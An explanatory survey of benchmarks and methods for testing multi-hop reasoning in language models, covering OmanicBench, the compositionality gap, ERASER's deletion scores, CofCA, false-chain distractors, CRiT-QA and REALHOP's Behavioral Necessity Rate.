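Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, introduced OmanicBench, which has 967 four-hop questions with an annotated answer for every step. They extended two-hop questions from MuSiQue with facts from Wikidata, and each question includes at least one calculation. Reviewers spent about 300 hours checking the questions. One asks which political party was founded in a certain country a certain number of years before 1968:

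1. The author of *Candida* is Bernard Shaw.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. A group of 7 people can form 35 different committees of 3.
4. The Irish party founded 35 years before 1968 is Fine Gael.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best accuracy with four answer options, scoring 73.1% with written reasoning and 55.4% without it. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score in late 2026 may be higher.

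Gu and colleagues also asked each step as a separate question, with the correct answers to earlier steps filled in. With written reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got between 93% and 96% of the first three steps right but only 80.1% of the fourth. In the example, the fourth step needs both a subtraction and the date a party was founded, so it is harder than the others even when the earlier answers are correct. Without written reasoning, the models' average error rate on the fourth step rose from about 28% to 33% when they had to use their own earlier answers.

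When a model got all four steps of a question right separately, its direct answer to the full question was right only about 60% of the time. Some of those correct answers may have been guesses, since each question had four options. If the models guessed at random whenever they failed to combine the steps, they combined them successfully in only about 47% of cases. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy on these questions by 21.9 points. It made no difference when a model had got three of the steps wrong, which suggests that written reasoning helps a model combine facts but cannot supply missing ones.

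In 2022, Press and colleagues called this kind of failure the compositionality gap. The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose separate steps it gets right, so it is about 40% for direct answers on OmanicBench. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on newer models with two-step tasks, such as going from a book to its author and then to the author's birth year. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. Among OpenAI's models, it was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers.

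OmanicBench's step scores come from separate questions, so they show which facts and calculations a model can handle, but not whether the steps the model writes while answering the full question are right.

### Evidence in text, tables and figures

*BRIDGE* (Xiang, Han and Ding, 2026) has 11,857 questions about 262 long computer science papers, with the evidence for an answer spread through the paper. Many questions require a reader to combine text with a table or figure. For example, one asks why a paper used only some types of fallacy, and the evidence includes both a passage and a table. Language models generated the questions, and a language model helped filter them.

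A model returns an answer and its evidence, and another language model grades both from 0 to 5. Tables were the hardest kind of evidence for most of the models. ChatGPT-5's overall grade averaged 4.63 when the main evidence was text, 4.54 for figures and 4.10 for tables. Its grades also fell when the evidence appeared later in the paper, from 4.69 for the first two pages to 3.88 for pages 11 to 20. The number of hops made little difference, averaging 4.43 for two hops and 4.42 for three or more. For these questions, finding and reading the evidence may be harder than chaining it together.

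Gemini's answer grade fell from 4.15 to 2.38 when it was given only the three pages that a search program rated most relevant. Its evidence grade fell much less, from 4.28 to 3.54. A model can apparently report the contents of its pages faithfully and still miss the page with the answer. The grades cover the evidence as a whole, so they do not show which step failed.

### Whether the text shows how the model reached its answer

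The gain from written reasoning on OmanicBench is evidence that the text can affect the answer, but it does not show that every written step mattered or that nothing else did. InstructGPT's explanations came before its answers and could have determined them, but the answers often did not follow from them.

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for intermediate answers inside a small Llama 3 model as it answered two-step questions without writing any reasoning. At each layer, they converted the model's internal state into a ranking of possible output words and checked how high the intermediate answer ranked. When the task was to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite showed up clearly before the Spanish word. When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name did not show up, even when the model got the year right. Some correct two-step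 answers therefore seem to come from a direct association between the question and the answer, although the method could have missed a name that the model stored in another form.

The experiment shows why a correct explanation can mislead, although it did not test written explanations. Suppose this model gives 1942 as the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*, then explains that Martin Scorsese directed the film and was born in 1942. Both steps are true and the answer follows from them, but the explanation is unfaithful if the model never used Scorsese's name to find the year.

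A correct citation can be just as uninformative about how the model reached its answer. In one test by Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT answered without any passages, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. Citation recall was 26.7 on ASQA and 15.5 on ELI5, so the attached passages fully supported some sentences. These passages cannot have influenced the answers, because ChatGPT never saw them.

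Correct citations, correct steps and faithful reasoning are therefore separate properties. The false step in the explanation about *Seito Shokun!* may even be faithful. If the model took the number 64 from the distractor, the step accurately records its mistake. The text alone doesn't show whether this happened, but changing the number in the distractor and asking again might.

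## Removing or changing evidence to test whether answers depend on it, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a piece of text by deleting or altering the text and running the model again. DeYoung and colleagues made this part of the scoring in ERASER, which covers seven datasets, including MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer when it reads the whole input *x*, and let *r* be the words that it marks as its evidence. ERASER's two scores are

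comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r*).

In an example with made-up probabilities, a model answers the CoS-E question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends. It gives "have fun" a probability of 0.80 and marks "hamburger with friends" as its evidence. Without those words the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.45. With only those words it is 0.70, so sufficiency is 0.10. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score.

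The deleted words are the ones the model marked, so neither score uses the gold evidence. FARM, the fact-removal score for HotpotQA, is similar but counts only changed answers, while ERASER also measures lost confidence in an answer that stays the same.

Some methods give every word a score instead of marking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. They compared three such methods on the same model, which labels answer options in MultiRC as true or false:

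| How the method scores a word | Agreement with gold evidence | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention (the weight the network gives it) | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient (the effect of a tiny change to it) | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME (the effect of altering the input many times) | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random scores | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with the human annotators, but deleting the words it ranked highest had barely more effect than deleting random ones. LIME agreed with the annotators least of the three methods but did best on both deletion scores. Plausibility and faithfulness clearly diverged here, though the deletion test favors LIME, which finds important words by much the same procedure. The pattern did not hold on e-SNLI, where LIME came first on all three measures.

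### Answers a model already knows

Deletion tests are harder to interpret when a model can answer from knowledge it learned in training, because deleting a supporting fact from the passage won't change its answer. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*?", which a language model correctly answered with "Mike Medavoy" without being given any text.

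One solution is to ask about events that happened after a model was trained. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about 2024. The models scored 28% to 33% without any text (guessing would give 25%) and 65% to 75% with retrieved text. On the older QASC questions, the same models scored 34% to 46% without text (guessing would give 12.5%). Knowledge of science probably explains some of the gap above guessing, although cues in the answer options may also have helped.

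Questions about recent events no longer test whether answers depend on the evidence once newer models have trained on those events. Questions about invented facts should remain useful longer, as long as the dataset stays out of the training data.

### Rewritten facts in CofCA

In *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to replace the names and other key terms in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. For each passage, GPT-4 wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question, along with the single-hop questions that lead to each answer. People checked the results.

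GPT-4's answer F1 was 82.3 on a sample of HotpotQA and 62.8 on CofCA's two-hop questions. That comparison mixes the effect of unfamiliar facts with the effect of different questions. A second experiment comes closer to isolating the facts. Wu and colleagues put 300 HotpotQA passages through the same two stages and used two-hop questions throughout. The table gives answer F1:

| Passages | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
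| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 78.6 | 86.9 |
| Key terms replaced | 70.5 | 78.4 |
| Key terms replaced and text reworded | 67.3 | 74.7 |

Most of the drop came with the new facts, which fits the idea that the models had been relying partly on memory. But more than a quarter came from rewording, which is not supposed to change any facts. Wu and colleagues point out that the first stage keeps the original sentence structure, so rewording may have removed a pattern familiar to the models. Translation into Chinese and back may also have made the passages less clear.

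Another test measured whether models that answered a two-hop question correctly could also answer both of its parts. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the two-hop questions correctly, but in almost a fifth of those cases it got at least one part wrong. GPT-3.5 got at least one part wrong in more than half of the cases where its two-hop answer was correct. Some of these errors may only be differences in naming, because the scoring required an exact match and would reject "Messi" if the answer key had "Lionel Messi".

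### Plausible wrong chains

Changing the facts prevents a model from answering from memory, but it can still use other shortcuts. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to block some of these by adding complete but wrong chains of evidence to HotpotQA. One question is who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The correct answer is Adam Dawes, who remade *Spy Hunter*. One added paragraph describes *Road Blaster*, a 1983 vehicular combat game by Atari, and another credits its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered correctly without these paragraphs but answered "Jonathan Fields" with them, even though the question named Bally Midway as the developer.

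To make such a chain, a program takes a HotpotQA question that Tang and colleagues had split into two single-hop parts and changes a detail in one part. For a question about the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games, it changes "home" to "playoff". GPT-4 then writes two paragraphs that replace two of the original distractors, one placing the playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena and the other giving that arena's capacity.

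The fake paragraphs that Jiang and Bansal had written in 2019 no longer troubled language models, but the false chains did. The two experiments used different questions, so each needs its own baseline (all scores are answer F1):

| Model | Before 2019 fakes | After 2019 fakes | Before false chains | After false chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-13B | 50.3 | 51.7 | 45.8 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 58.0 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 48.4 |
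| Llama-2-70B | 53.9 | 54.6 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | – | 77.2 | 52.7 |

With two false chains instead of one, GPT-3.5 fell from 78.5 to 43.1, and GPT-4 lost 14 points.

It is less clear that the models failed because the false paragraphs formed a chain. Bhuiya and colleagues also tested unconnected paragraphs, taken from different false chains. Llama-2-70B lost 15.6 points with connected paragraphs and 12.8 with unconnected ones, while GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with unconnected ones. Most of the drop seems to come from text that nearly matches the question, whether or not the paragraphs form a chain.

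Bhuiya and colleagues note that tests of this kind have only "negative predictive power". A drop in score exposes a weakness, but a steady score doesn't prove that a model reasons over several hops. Llama-2-13B was not misled by the 2019 paragraphs, but it still scored an F1 of 44.2 on the DiRe probe's inputs, which lack one of the gold paragraphs, compared with 68.7 on intact questions.

### Invented entities and false chains in CRiT-QA

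CRiT-QA combines both changes. It starts from MuSiQue, whose questions come with an answer for each step. A language model replaces each of these answers with an invented one and rewrites the gold paragraphs to match, but the question stays the same. For the question about *UHF*, the new text would name an invented distributor with an invented founder. The model then adds one false chain per hop, each diverging from the correct chain at a different step. A false chain might follow a company that advertised the film instead of the one that distributed it.

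Yun and colleagues added these changes one at a time. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly:

| What the model received | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and original gold paragraphs | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Question and rewritten paragraphs | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Question, rewritten paragraphs and false chains | 44.27 | 19.30 |
| Question only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

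For Gemini-2.5-Pro with false chains, *CRiT-QA* reports 44.27 in its main results and 47.74 in this experiment. The table uses 44.27 because it is consistent with the model's scores on two-, three- and four-hop questions (44.89, 45.13 and 40.74), which are all below 47.74.

The zeros confirm that a model can't recall an invented answer. They don't show that it needs every step, since with the text it could still pick out a name of the right type. The fall from the first row to the second is also ambiguous. Because the question still names a real film, a model that knows the real founder has to set that knowledge aside, and it may fail to do so even if it can follow the chain. Yun and colleagues told the models to use only the text, but that instruction may not always have worked.

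Every model scored lowest on four-hop questions. These questions also come with four false chains instead of two, so the drop can't be attributed to longer reasoning alone. Yun and colleagues add that a language model wrote both the rewritten and the false paragraphs, and that its style might make some of them recognizable.

### The Behavioral Necessity Rate

All these results are drops in accuracy, which say little about the answers a model still gets right. Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, start from the correct answers instead. They take the questions that a model answers correctly with the full text, delete the evidence for one step at a time, and count how often the model then fails. They call the result the Behavioral Necessity Rate (BNR):

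BNR = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*n*ᵢ) Σₕ (1 − *D*ᵢₕ).

Here *N* is the number of questions answered correctly with the full text, and *n*ᵢ is the number of steps in question *i*. *D*ᵢₕ is 1 if the model still answers question *i* correctly without the evidence for step *h*, and 0 otherwise.

One of their examples concerns a manuscript by the son of Evan Hale, an invented person. Put as a question, it would be "Which museum displays the manuscript that Evan Hale's son wrote?" It has three steps:

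1. Evan Hale's son is Liam Hale.
2. Liam Hale wrote *Winter Letters*.
3. Harbor Museum displays *Winter Letters*.

A false chain can run alongside it, in which Evan's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, now at West Museum. Suppose a model answers the question correctly with and without the false chain in the text, and then responds to the deletions as follows:

| Evidence deleted | Answer without the false chain | Answer with the false chain |
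| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | Harbor Museum | West Museum |
| Step 2 | Harbor Museum | West Museum |
| Step 3 | A wrong guess | West Museum |
| Share of steps needed | 1/3 | 3/3 |

Without the false chain, the text mentions only one museum, so the model doesn't need to know who wrote what. The BNR counts each question equally, however many steps it has. If the only other question in the test had two steps and the model needed both, the BNR would be (1/3 + 1) / 2, or 0.67.

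### An audit of five benchmarks

Tao and colleagues measured the BNR of DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 MuSiQue questions and 300 from each of four other benchmarks. One of these was the set of false chains by Bhuiya and colleagues. Another was FalseCoTQA (2025), which adds false chains of reasoning to existing multi-hop questions. As a control, they also deleted a similar amount of text that was not gold evidence. The table gives averages for the three models, in percent:

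| Benchmark | BNR | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, control deletion | Accuracy, one step deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| HotpotQA with false chains | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

The control deletion barely changed accuracy on most of the benchmarks, so the losses after deleting a step come from the missing evidence rather than from deleting text in general. But on HotpotQA, about five in six correct answers stayed correct after a step was deleted. Even MuSiQue, which was filtered to remove questions with skippable steps, had a BNR of only 27.4%. The filtering used much weaker models trained on far less text.

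Part of the gap between MuSiQue and the other two standard benchmarks may come from how the researchers removed evidence. They deleted a whole gold paragraph for MuSiQue, but only the supporting sentences from one article for HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, so the rest of the paragraph could still contain a useful hint in those two.

Like the DiRe probe, these deletions show what a model can do without some of the evidence, not whether it ignored that evidence when it was present. The instructions also encouraged models to answer from memory, because they asked only for an answer and gave no option to report that the text was incomplete. A low BNR is therefore strong evidence that the questions don't require every step, but weaker evidence about how a model answers them when nothing is missing.

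### Rebuilding MuSiQue

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the 790 MuSiQue questions so that each step would matter:

1. Replace the names in the question, the evidence and the answer with invented ones. Unlike in CRiT-QA, the question no longer names anyone the model could know about.
2. Split some facts into two that work only together. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* under entry E7 of an exhibition catalogue, and another names Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.
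3. Add false chains that break one relation, such as "nephew" in place of "son". Every step needs at least one complete false chain aimed at it.
4. Insert the new sentences into the existing passages and leave the original text as background.
5. Check the facts and wording, and fix the dataset before running any deletion tests.

The average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full text fell from 86–89% to 68.5–83.5%, depending on the model. BNR rose just as much on the questions that models got right in both versions, so a change in which questions they answered correctly doesn't explain the increase. Models kept 90% to 93% of their correct answers to the rebuilt questions after a control deletion, compared with about 6% after a step was deleted. About two thirds of the wrong answers given with the full text were the end of a false chain.

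Tao and colleagues also rebuilt 81 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that links its questions to Wikipedia articles. The three models answered about 98% of the original questions correctly, with a BNR of 7% to 8%. On the rebuilt questions, the BNR was about 89%. FRAMES doesn't mark the steps, so a language model had to infer them, and some deletions may have removed sentences that weren't essential.

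Some of the increase on MuSiQue is automatic, because deleting the last step should remove the only mention of an invented answer, which no model can guess. The rebuilt set has 430 two-hop, 244 three-hop and 116 four-hop questions, so the last step alone would give a BNR of about 41% even if models needed none of the others. To reach 94.4%, the models must also have failed about nine times out of ten when an earlier step was deleted. Those failures are still a large effect, and they are the part of the result that bears on multi-hop reasoning.

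Even so, a model can need a sentence without making the intended inference from it. If the rebuilt text said "Evan Hale's son, Liam Hale, wrote *Winter Letters*", a model could match the words "Evan Hale's son" and then look for the title elsewhere. It would fail without the sentence, even though it had worked out nothing about Evan's family. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the BNR measures whether an answer survives a deletion, not whether the model used the step internally. A stricter test would change the relation instead of deleting it. If the text were changed so that Liam was Evan's nephew and the author of *Cedar Pages* was his son, a model that follows the relations should change its answer to West Museum.

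### Harder tests and more informative ones

Lower accuracy is easy to produce. Blurring half the words in a passage would do it, without making the remaining correct answers any better as evidence of reasoning. Tao and colleagues separated the two effects by adding their changes in stages to 73 MuSiQue questions. "Strict" false chains go wrong only at the step they target, while "flexible" ones may go wrong later. The earlier models are six older systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1:

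| Version | Accuracy, earlier models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Rewritten evidence only | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| With flexible false chains | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| With strict false chains | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| With both | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

Rewriting the evidence barely made the questions harder for current models, but it more than doubled the BNR. By the same calculation as before, though, the last step accounts for about 41 of the 57.9 points. The models could still answer without an earlier step roughly 70% of the time. They could no longer answer from memorized facts, but they could find the answer without following the chain. Adding false chains made answers depend on most of the earlier steps, but lowered accuracy by about ten points.

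By contrast, the current models scored about 24 points lower on FalseCoTQA than on MuSiQue, yet FalseCoTQA's BNR was lower than that of the rewritten questions without false chains. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. The final questions were too hard to be informative about the earlier models, which answered so few correctly that Tao and colleagues did not calculate a BNR for them.

A benchmark can also be informative by telling models apart. To separate models more clearly, Tao and colleagues wrote 216 questions about fictional facts and hid the evidence in documents of up to 575,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from LongBench v2, a benchmark for long texts. Sixteen models had scored within 14 points of one another on the corresponding original questions. On the new questions, in the same multiple-choice format, their scores ranged over 59 points, from 35.2% for Qwen 3.7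 Max to 94.4% for Claude Opus 5. The BNR was above 96% for the three models tested. But the new questions share little with the originals except the style of task, and a model must find a few invented sentences in a very long document to answer them. The wider spread may therefore be due as much to differences in searching as in reasoning.
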